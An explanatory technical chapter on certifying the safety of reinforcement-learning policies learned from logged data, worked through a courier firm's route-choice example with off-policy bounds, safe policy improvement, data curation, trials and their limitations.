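For 95% confidence and 1,000 trips, the square root is 0.0387. The largest weight in the A/B mix is 2.43, so the bound is 0.100 + 2.43 × 0.0387 = 0.194, and the mix fails the test. More data would not change this result, because the mix's estimated cost equals the limit and any margin puts the bound above it.

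For always taking C, the estimate is 0, the largest weight is 200 and the bound is 7.7, which is uninformative because the incident rate can't exceed 1. Dividing n by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size, which is 668 trips for the mix and 5 for always taking C.

Other bounds can be computed from the same 1,000 trips. The *empirical Bernstein* inequality uses the observed variance, so the largest weight matters less. A normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The exact bounds found earlier by counting incidents on each route use no weights.

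| Method | A/B mix | Always C |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Importance-sampling estimate | 0.100 | 0 |
| Hoeffding upper bound | 0.194 | 7.7 |
| Empirical Bernstein upper bound | 0.162 | 1.7 |
| Normal approximation | 0.12 | 0 |
| Exact bounds from counts | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The exact bound for the mix adds separate 95% bounds for A and B, so its guarantee is only 90%. The normal approximation gives tighter intervals, but it fails badly for C, where five identical outcomes have a standard error of zero and so produce an interval of zero width. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* says that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead. When a cost is rare, these approximations can make a dangerous policy look safe.

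Under Hoeffding's bound, the firm could send at most 23% of its vans by B and would earn 1.46 per trip, compared with 1.95 for the best mix.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible weight, even if no logged episode comes near it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows the effect on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control problem, with 20 steps per episode. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest in 100,000 logged episodes was around 316. For a return between 0 and 1, with a sample average of 0.191, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703.

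They solve this by capping each weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one, and its margin depends on the threshold instead of the largest possible weight. A high threshold widens the margin, while a low one discards too much of the return. The theorem requires the threshold to be chosen without using the data that the bound is calculated from, so they choose it using a twentieth of the episodes and calculate the bound from the rest. On mountain car, the lower bound was 0.154.

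They also tested the method on a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website, where an agent chose between two groups of advertisements over 20 steps. Users clicked on only about 0.38% of steps under the existing policy. The new policy raised the expected clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086, but it took two million logged episodes to show with 95% confidence that this was an improvement. Constraint violations can be at least as rare as clicks, so showing a similar difference in cost with the same confidence could take a similar amount of data.

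The firm needs an upper bound on cost, but capping would lower the estimate by removing some of the most expensive episodes. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) obtains upper bounds by reversing the variable's sign, applying the lower bound and reversing the sign again. However, the cap then acts on the smallest costs, and the long tail of heavily weighted, expensive episodes remains.

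If an episode costs at most 1, a safer reversal is to define its safety as 1 minus its cost and estimate that instead. A lower bound L on average safety gives an upper bound of 1 − L on average cost, and capping is valid again.

The reversal also fixes a problem with missing data. Thomas and colleagues prove that when the new policy takes actions missing from the log, importance sampling underestimates its return on average. This keeps a lower bound on reward valid, but the same error makes costs look too low. If the firm sent 80% of its vans by A and 20% by an unlogged route, the usual estimate would be 0.008 incidents per trip, as though the new route had no incidents. Counting safe trips instead gives 0.208, as though every trip on the new route had an incident.

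*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies high-confidence evaluation to constraints. A step costs 1 if it violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode, so the total cost is a discounted probability of failure. Because the maximum cost is 1, it is practical to subtract the cost from its maximum and bound the resulting safety score. In a 1,000-step task that continues after violations and allows 10 of them, an episode could cost 1,000, so a bound on the safety score would have to be accurate to within 1% to be useful.

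### Intervals from models and worst cases

*Bootstrapping* uses resampling instead of a theoretical margin to bound the estimate. Hanna and colleagues draw many new datasets from the logged episodes, with replacement, and estimate the policy's value from each one. A 95% upper bound on cost would be the 95th percentile of these estimates. One of their methods fits a model of the environment to each resampled dataset and simulates the new policy in that model. The other uses a weighted doubly robust estimator and fits a single model to the whole log.

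Both methods needed far less data than importance sampling in their tests, but Hanna and colleagues call the bounds only "semi-safe" because bootstrapping only approximates the allowed error rate and gives no guarantee for a finite sample. The bound is about 0.12 for the A/B mix and 0 for always taking C, which was also 0 with the critics trained on resampled trips. About 0.7% of the resampled logs contain no trip by C. Even if the model predicted an incident on every trip in those cases, the 95% bound would stay at 0.

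A model can also be wrong in a way that more data doesn't cure, for example if its equations can't describe the real dynamics. Hanna and colleagues bound this bias by

2L × c_max × √(2 × D)

where L is the episode length, c_max the largest cost per step and D an importance-weighted divergence between the real episodes and the simulated ones. For a day of 20 deliveries and D = 0.001, the bias could be as large as 1.8 incidents, when the firm's allowance for the day is 2. They consider the bound too loose to use as a safety margin, but it does identify the situations in which a model is likely to mislead.

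Wang and colleagues instead calculate the worst case over a set of plausible environments. For each state, they surround the logged distribution of actions and next states with a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains every distribution reachable by moving a limited amount of probability a limited distance. The least and most favourable distributions in the ball give the two ends of the interval. They weight each state by how often the new policy visits it, which avoids multiplying ratios over the episode.

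Unlike in COptiDICE's worst case, probability can move to outcomes that the log doesn't contain. Suppose that changing a clean trip into one with an incident counts as a distance of 1, trips can't change routes, and the ball has a radius of 0.005. Moving 0.5% of the log's probability then raises the estimated cost of the A/B mix from 0.100 to 0.112. Moving the same amount on route C gives all five of its trips an incident, which raises the estimated cost of always taking C from 0 to 1.

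The interval is a valid confidence interval only if the radius is large enough. The method assumes finite sets of states and actions and accurate action ratios. But it doesn't require the logged steps to be independent, which they rarely are in real logs, and it can allow for conditions that change after the data was collected.

Other intervals get tighter by assuming more about the value function. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) assumes that the function changes gradually between similar states and actions. As the sample grew, the method's relative lower bound rose from −0.131 to 0.850, while the bound from Thomas and colleagues stayed within 0.01 of zero. The assumption suits a smooth reward better than a cost that jumps, as at the edge of a cliff. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also reports tighter bounds,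 provided that the true Q-function belongs to the chosen function class. Wang and colleagues note that this method's interval shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an interval for the result of a single new episode instead of the average. The interval contains that result with the chosen probability, minus an error term for the estimated weights. This suits a chance limit better than an expected-cost limit. However, a trip by the A/B mix has an incident 10% of the time, so a 95% interval for its cost has to include both 0 and 1.

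### How the estimators do on cost

Le and colleagues compared FQE with per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator and its weighted version. They used each method to estimate the constraint cost of one policy in each of two control tasks, using 10% to 100% of the logged data, with 30 random subsets at each size. On the FrozenLake grid, FQE was about as accurate as the two doubly robust methods, and its estimate approached the true cost as the data grew. On CarRacing, FQE was much more accurate than the other three methods.

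Per-decision importance sampling typically estimated the cost on CarRacing as 0. The policy was deterministic and episodes lasted up to 469 steps, so the logged driver eventually took an action that the new policy would not, and the importance weight became zero. A cost estimate of 0 makes a policy look perfectly safe, whereas a reward estimate of 0 would at least discourage deployment. Le and colleagues tried making the policy slightly random, but large errors remained.

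The doubly robust methods had a different handicap: Le and colleagues gave them a learned simulator that could not predict accurately more than a few steps ahead. It compressed each image to 32 numbers and predicted the next ones with a recurrent network. Le and colleagues point out that FQE could have supplied the critic instead, so the experiment is better evidence against that simulator than against doubly robust estimation.

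*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a variant of CAPS, the policy-switching method, on all 38 tasks in the standard benchmark. In this variant, FQE critics supply both the cost and the reward estimates. The cost critics often put every action over the limit, so the system chose the action with the lowest estimated cost and earned little reward. When FQE replaced only the reward estimates, the results were comparable to those of the original method. The paper's explanation matches Wu and colleagues' argument that the size of an error matters more for cost than for reward. The paper doesn't compare the FQE estimates with measured costs, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

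In this test, FQE seems to have overestimated cost, while the critics in earlier experiments underestimated it. An operator therefore can't correct the error by adding a fixed amount to every estimate.

Even a small estimation error can put a policy on the wrong side of the cost limit. Suppose the firm accepts a mix if its importance-sampling estimate is at most 0.1. With 1,000 logged trips, an unsafe mix with a true cost of 0.11 passes about 27% of the time, and a safe mix with a true cost of 0.09 fails about 23% of the time.

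CAPS shows a similar pattern across cost limits. One version was trained once and tested at several limits. With a limit of 40 on the SafetyGymnasium tasks and 20 on the others, it was safe on 33 of the 38 tasks. When both limits were a quarter as large, it was safe on 18. Some of its policies may have been unable to reach such low costs, but a tighter limit also leaves less room for error.

Rare incidents make estimates noisy, and logging more incidents can reduce the noise. For estimating the cost of the A/B mix by importance sampling, the best log of 1,000 trips would have about 80% by B, the hurried driver. This would cut the standard error from 0.015 to 0.008, but the log would contain 162 incidents. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this conflict by choosing a data-collecting policy that minimises variance under a cost constraint.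 A rival method that minimised variance alone incurred more than 1.5 times the cost of running the policy being evaluated.

### Bounds for a policy chosen from the same log

All these bounds assume a policy chosen in advance, but an offline learner chooses its policy because it looks good on the logged data. If the firm calculates separate 95% bounds for 20 unsafe policies and deploys any that passes, it has up to a 64% chance of deploying an unsafe policy, assuming the errors are independent. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that ordinary machine learning can choose between models by their validation performance, but offline reinforcement learning would have to estimate that performance by off-policy evaluation.

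If the firm lists its candidates in advance, it can divide the allowed error probability among them. With 20 candidates, each gets a 99.75% bound, which makes Hoeffding's margin 1.41 times as wide. With a million candidates, the factor is only 2.4. The firm can't list the candidates for a neural network this way, because training can return any setting of its weights.

The three routes are an easy case because the cost of any mix is a weighted average of the routes' incident rates. If the firm calculates a 98.3% bound for each route, all three hold together with probability at least 95%, and whenever they do, the resulting bound on every possible mix holds too. The firm can then search as many mixes as it likes. The bounds are about 0.02 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.56 for C. The best mix that passes sends 32% of vans by B and earns 1.64 per trip, compared with 35% by B under the separate 95%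 bounds used earlier.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh apply the guarantee to the learning algorithm instead of to one policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. Berducci and Grosu also define safety as a property of the algorithm. This definition accounts for the algorithm's choice among policies, but the guarantee still depends on a valid bound for the final policy, usually from data that the learner did not use to choose it.

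## What can be certified before deployment

The simplest way to get a valid bound for a policy learned from a log is to split the log. The firm uses some trips to choose a mix of routes, then calculates an upper bound on the mix's cost from the remaining trips, which played no part in the choice. The firm deploys the mix if the bound is within the limit and otherwise carries on as before.

### Testing on held-out trips

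In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), a 2015 algorithm by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in the journal *Science* under the name *Seldonian algorithms*. The user specifies a behaviour to avoid and its largest acceptable probability, and the algorithm may return "no solution found" instead of a policy. The guarantee depends on this option, because an algorithm that always had to return a policy would return an unsafe one whenever the logged data supported no safe one.

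Hoeffding's bound let the firm send 23% of its vans by B and earn 1.46 per trip instead of 1.95, but only if it chose the mix before seeing any of the 1,000 trips. If the firm chooses the mix with 400 trips and tests it on the other 600, the largest share of vans it can send by B and still expect to pass the test falls to 20%, and the reward falls to 1.40 per trip.

A mix on this boundary would fail the test about half the time, because the test trips may contain slightly more incidents than expected. To pass almost nine times in ten, the firm would have to cut B to 15% and earn 1.30. If the test fails, the firm can't adjust the mix and test it again on the same 600 trips, because it would then be using the test data to choose the mix.

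Berducci and Grosu say that a realistic assessment of an automated car's behaviour has to consider more than 200 requirements. The firm can test one candidate policy against all of them without the wider margins it would need to test many candidates, because a policy that breaks a requirement still has to pass the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. But each added requirement makes a good policy less likely to be approved. If a safe policy passes each test 99% of the time, independently, it passes all 200 only 13% of the time.

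A guarantee for each policy update weakens over repeated updates. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a car's current policy only when a lower bound on the candidate's performance, calculated from test data, exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. According to the paper, performance should rise monotonically over successive updates. But if each update has a 5% chance of making the policy worse, ten independent updates have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. The rule also ignores uncertainty in the current policy's estimated performance.

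The 5% in these tests is a share of possible test sets. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies one-off decisions with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether to treat a patient. It bounds the probability, averaged over both datasets and patients, that the next patient gets the treatment and does worse than without it. Patients for whom the evidence is too weak go untreated. Average-cost limits miss this kind of harm, because a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms 40% by the same amount still improves the average. But a rule that harmed everyone in 10% of datasets and nobody in the rest would satisfy a 10% limit on this probability, whereas a held-out test at 5% would not allow it.

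### Improving on the logged policy

The firm knows more about its existing dispatching policy than about any other, because the log amounts to 1,000 trials of it. With 47 incidents in those trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the policy's cost is about 0.06, and calculating it requires no importance weights or critics. A method that guarantees a new policy will do no worse than the logged one can use this bound.

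*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) presents such a method, SPIBB, which guarantees with high probability that the new policy's reward is at least about as high as the logged policy's. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer than a chosen number of times, the new policy copies the logged policy's probability for it. Otherwise, the learner can optimise freely. With a threshold of 50 trips, the firm would keep C at 0.5% and send everything else by B. Its reward would rise from 1.405 to 3.0, but because SPIBB considers only reward, its incidents would also rise, from 0.05 to 0.20 per trip.

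*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee so that the new policy does at least as well as the logged one on each objective separately. On the courier's log, with C's share fixed, this leaves only the log's own mix, since more trips by B raise the cost and fewer lower the reward. The firm would be safe but gain nothing, and would leave about half its allowance unused. A log that contains plain mistakes, such as a detour that is both slower and more dangerous, leaves more room for improvement. Satija and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and on hospital data, where the policy chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.

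A policy can also do no worse than the log and still exceed the cost limit. The hurried driver's log averages 0.162 incidents per trip, so a policy with a cost of 0.16 would satisfy the guarantee but break the limit of 0.1. The guarantee ensures that the new policy meets the limit only if the logged policy's cost is below the limit by more than the method's tolerance.

Under SPIBB's threshold, 49 trips count as no evidence and 50 as enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with an allowance for total change, and changes to uncertain actions use up more of it. If the uncertainty of a route is one over the square root of its number of trips, moving 1% of the vans from A to C uses as much of the allowance as moving 4.5% from A to B. When nobody recorded the behaviour policy, the learner has to estimate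 it first, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).

HCPI can also return a policy closer to the logged one. The version that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* uses for comparison blends the trained and logged policies in steps of 10% and returns the blend with the highest lower bound. The comparison includes error rates δ of 0.9 and 1, which, as the paper points out, correspond to 10% and 0% confidence. Stricter settings presumably improved the policy too little to compete, so these results don't show how HCPI performs at a useful level of confidence.

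### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming certify the data instead of the policy. Their method suits an operator who can't assign a cost to each step but can recognise unsafe behaviour. A person compares pairs of short clips and says which looks safer. Separately, they judge whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes went over budget.

A group of networks learns from the comparisons to assign each state a value, so that the safer clip in a pair has the higher total. An episode's score is the average value of its states. The method then trains a policy to imitate the highest-scoring episodes.

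The method uses the 200 judgements to decide how many episodes to select. Suppose the log has 1,000 episodes. The method starts with the top 15%, or 150 episodes, which will include about 30 of the judged ones. If more than 25% of the 150 were unsafe, there would be at least 38 unsafe episodes, and a random sample of 30 would contain four or fewer of these only 7% of the time. Haroon and Fleming allow an error rate of 10%, so the method certifies the selection if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. It then tries larger selections, up to the top 70%, and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction for multiple tests, because it can certify a bad selection only by passing the first bad one it reaches, which happens at most 10% of the time.

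That 10% is the chance, over the random choice of episodes to judge, that the method issues a wrong certificate, not the chance that a certificate is wrong once issued. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw thousands of times on each task. On a task where a point robot steers to a goal, 65% of draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On the four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Dividing 10% by the certification rate gives an upper bound on the share of certificates that are wrong. This bound is 15% for the point robot, but it is above 100% for the four-legged one and therefore uninformative. An operator with a single set of judgements can estimate the certification rate, but the estimate was too high on tasks where certificates were rare.

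More judgements help only if the score can be used to find a safe enough selection. On the point robot's task, the method would need about 360 judgements to issue a certificate 90% of the time. If every possible selection is more than 25% unsafe, a certificate is unlikely with any number of judgements. When the method can't issue one, it returns a smaller selection and labels it uncertified.

The tests covered 15 simulated robot tasks, with budgets of 20 or 25.

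| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | None | 2 |
| COptiDICE | Cost of every step | 2 |
| Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) | Cost of every step | 4 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | Cost of every step | 5 |
| Certified Safety Curation | Clip comparisons and 200 judgements | 12 |
| BC-Safe | A judgement on every episode | 12 |

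Only four of the 12 safe policies came from certified selections. The other eight came from the uncertified fallback, so the result mostly supports selecting and cloning whole episodes, rather than the certificate. A classifier trained directly on 200 judgements kept 11 tasks within budget, but it used all of the judgements, leaving none for an audit. On every task where the baseline CDT was safe, it earned more reward than Certified Safety Curation, and it was safe on seven tasks when Haroon and Fleming picked its best cost target for each.

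Haroon and Fleming illustrate the benefit of selecting whole episodes with a corridor where every step offers a safe and a risky action. In the logged data, 20% of drivers always choose the safe action and the rest choose it 70% of the time. A policy that imitates all the steps picks the safe action 76% of the time, so only 6% of its ten-step trips are free of risky actions. Cloning only the trips without risky actions gives a perfectly safe policy. This works because the risky action always has a cost. The courier's clean trips are partly due to luck, so selecting them changes very little.

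Clean data can still produce an unsafe policy, as happened with Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The fallback selection was 14.5% unsafe, within the 25% target, but the cloned policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. BC-Safe, whose training data contained no unsafe episodes, had a cost of 37. A larger selection gave a cost of 15, so too little data may be part of the cause. A standard bound, given by Haroon and Fleming, limits the cost that cloning adds to twice the square of the episode length, times the largest cost per step, times the average cloning error. With 1,000 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and an error of 0.001, the bound is 2,000, twice the highest cost an episode can have.

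The 25% target can be too loose. The hurried driver's log has incidents on 16.2% of trips, so it could get a certificate without any filtering, but a policy cloned from it would break the courier's limit.

Other learners can also train on a certified selection. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. On the point robot's task, its cost fell from 36.8 to 5.4, but its reward also fell, from 20.2 to 5.2. With a looser target of 40% unsafe episodes, CDT exceeded the budget with at least one selection on each of the four navigation tasks.

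### Trials after training

A firm that allows some trials can test the policy directly. If the policy has no incidents in n independent trips, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is roughly 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is at most 0.1 takes 29 trips without an incident, and showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A firm that sends out one van a day would need about a month to complete 29 trips and 82 years to complete 30,000.

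A safe policy can fail such a test. A mix with a true incident rate of 0.05 has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trips without an incident. With 200 trips, the firm can allow up to 12 incidents and still support the claim that the rate is at most 0.1. The same mix would pass this longer test about 80% of the time, but the trial would cause about ten incidents.

Large dangers show up after fewer trips. Ten trial trips by route C would cause four incidents on average, with a 0.6% chance of none. The firm could not tell from the log's five incident-free trips whether C was dangerous, but ten more trips would probably settle it.

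Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, say that mismatches between a log and a new policy cause biases that are hard to remove, so people who train offline still rely heavily on trials. They give the example of Google's data-centre cooling, where each step takes five minutes, so a million steps would take more than nine years. To get more from each trial, they collect data with a separate policy, which they design so that its expected cost in each state is at most a chosen multiple of the tested policy's cost. If the firm tested a policy that always takes C, this limit would still allow 0.4 incidents per trip. The data-collecting policy is also designed to estimate reward, so it may skip actions that earn nothing and leave their costs unmeasured.

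*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) requires that, after every episode, the trial policies' total safety score be at least a fixed fraction of what a known safe default would have achieved. Suppose the firm uses A as the default and requires 95% as many incident-free trips as A would give. If C's true rate is 0.4, the firm can make about one trip by C for every seven by A, so it would need about 230 trips to try C 29 times. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that in some problems no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even one that knows how variable the rewards are.

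Haroon and Fleming also ran their finished policies. Pooling 100 episodes from each policy, they put the chance that an episode exceeds its budget at no more than 22%, compared with 63% for behavior cloning on the full dataset. To bound the average cost, they needed 2,000 more episodes per policy, because a single episode could cost as much as 1,000. All five training runs passed on 10 of the 15 tasks.

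On one circling task, two of the five runs produced policies with costs of 59 and 28 against a budget of 25, while the other three were between 4.7 and 7.3. The average cost was within budget, so the task counted as safe. Inspecting the selected data would not have reliably identified the two bad policies before they ran.

The table compares the kinds of certificate.

| Certificate | What it covers | What the probability is over | If the evidence is too weak |
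|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The chosen policy's average cost | The test episodes | The firm keeps its old policy |
| SPIBB | Reward compared with the logged policy | The log | The new policy copies the logged one |
| Haroon and Fleming | The share of unsafe episodes in the training set | Which episodes get judged | The selection is labelled uncertified |
| Jin and Egami | Harm to the next person | The data and that person | The person goes untreated |
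| Trials | The tested policy's incident rate or average cost | The trial episodes | The firm runs more trials or stops |

### The argument against offline certification

All of these except the trials can work from logged data alone. There is an argument that such data can't certify a new policy's safety:

1. To improve on the log, a policy has to take some actions that the log contains rarely or never.
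2. For an action with no logged examples, such as route D, the same log is equally likely in an environment where the action is safe and in one where it is dangerous.
3. A certificate has to be valid in both environments.
4. A procedure that certifies the action in the safe environment is therefore equally likely to certify it in the dangerous one.

It follows that a valid 95% procedure would certify D at most 5% of the time, even if D never had an incident.

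Route C's five logged trips help only slightly. If C's true rate were just above 0.1, all five trips would be clean 59% of the time. A valid procedure can approve such a route at most 5% of the time, so after five clean trips it can approve C at most 0.05/0.59, or 8.5%, of the time. Even if C were perfectly safe, it would be certified at most 8.5% of the time. This maximum rises with each clean trip and reaches 100% at 29.

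One reply is that improvement doesn't always require rarely logged actions. The two mixes that passed earlier, one under Hoeffding's bound and the other under a separate bound for each route, both earn more than the log without using C. How much a policy can improve this way depends on how much reward the well-logged actions offer. This approach is also harder to apply to long episodes. To certify a 100-step trip one step at a time, the firm would need to show that each step had an incident rate below 0.001, which takes about 3,000 clean examples of every action in every state that the policy uses.

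Another approach is to add assumptions that rule out the dangerous environment. Suppose route D runs parallel to route A, and an engineer is confident that their incident rates differ by at most 0.05. A's upper bound is 0.018, so D's is 0.068, and the firm can send every van by D and earn 5 per trip. The certificate is only as reliable as the engineer's judgement, which can't be tested against the log because the log has no trips by D.

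The firm can also make a weaker claim by averaging over environments instead of requiring a statement to be true in every one, as in the earlier calculation that put C's expected incident rate at 0.08. That average is a valid description of the firm's uncertainty, but it doesn't limit the incident rate if C is one of the dangerous routes. SPIBB weakens the claim by comparing the policy with the log, and Certified Safety Curation does so by certifying the training data.

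The last reply is to accept the argument and refuse to certify policies that rely on untested actions. The argument shows only that a valid procedure will usually refuse such policies, not that no valid procedure exists. Refusals can be useful if they show the firm which routes to try. For C, the firm needs at least 24 more clean trips.

### Conditions that no test checks

A policy that uses only well-logged actions can still be unsafe if the log is misleading. Suppose the dispatcher used B only on dry mornings, and the log doesn't record the weather. On wet mornings, which make up 40% of the year, B's incident rate would be 0.6 instead of the logged 0.2. A policy that chooses B by coin toss would use it in both kinds of weather, so B's average rate would be 0.36.

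Statisticians call the weather in this example a *hidden confounder* because it affects both the choice of route and the outcome. Importance weights don't correct for it, and more data makes the problem worse. With a million logged trips, the firm's margins would be so narrow that it could certify a mix that sends nearly 47% of trips by B and has a true cost of about 0.18. Jin and Egami assume that there are no hidden confounders. Even then, if the treatment probabilities are unknown, their guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. The sepsis data that Satija and colleagues use may have hidden confounders, since doctors can respond to signs that the record leaves out. A firm that chose routes at random and recorded the probabilities would avoid the problem.

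The environment can also change after the log ends. If roadworks doubled B's incident rate to 0.40, the best mix would have a cost of 0.195, but the mix with 23% by B would still be just under the limit. The wide margin in Hoeffding's bound would have protected the firm by accident, since the bound applies only to the road conditions in the log. A trial can detect only changes that have already happened.

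Finally, the recorded costs may be wrong. If drivers reported only half of their incidents, the true rates would be 0.02 for A and 0.40 for B, and the mix that gives B a 23% share would have a rate of 0.107, just over the limit. Haroon and Fleming tested their method with up to 30% of the clip comparisons reversed, and its certificates remained valid because the comparisons affect only the scores. However, the 200 judgements were always correct in these tests. If a judge missed one unsafe episode in five, a certificate for 25% would allow a true unsafe share of about 31%.
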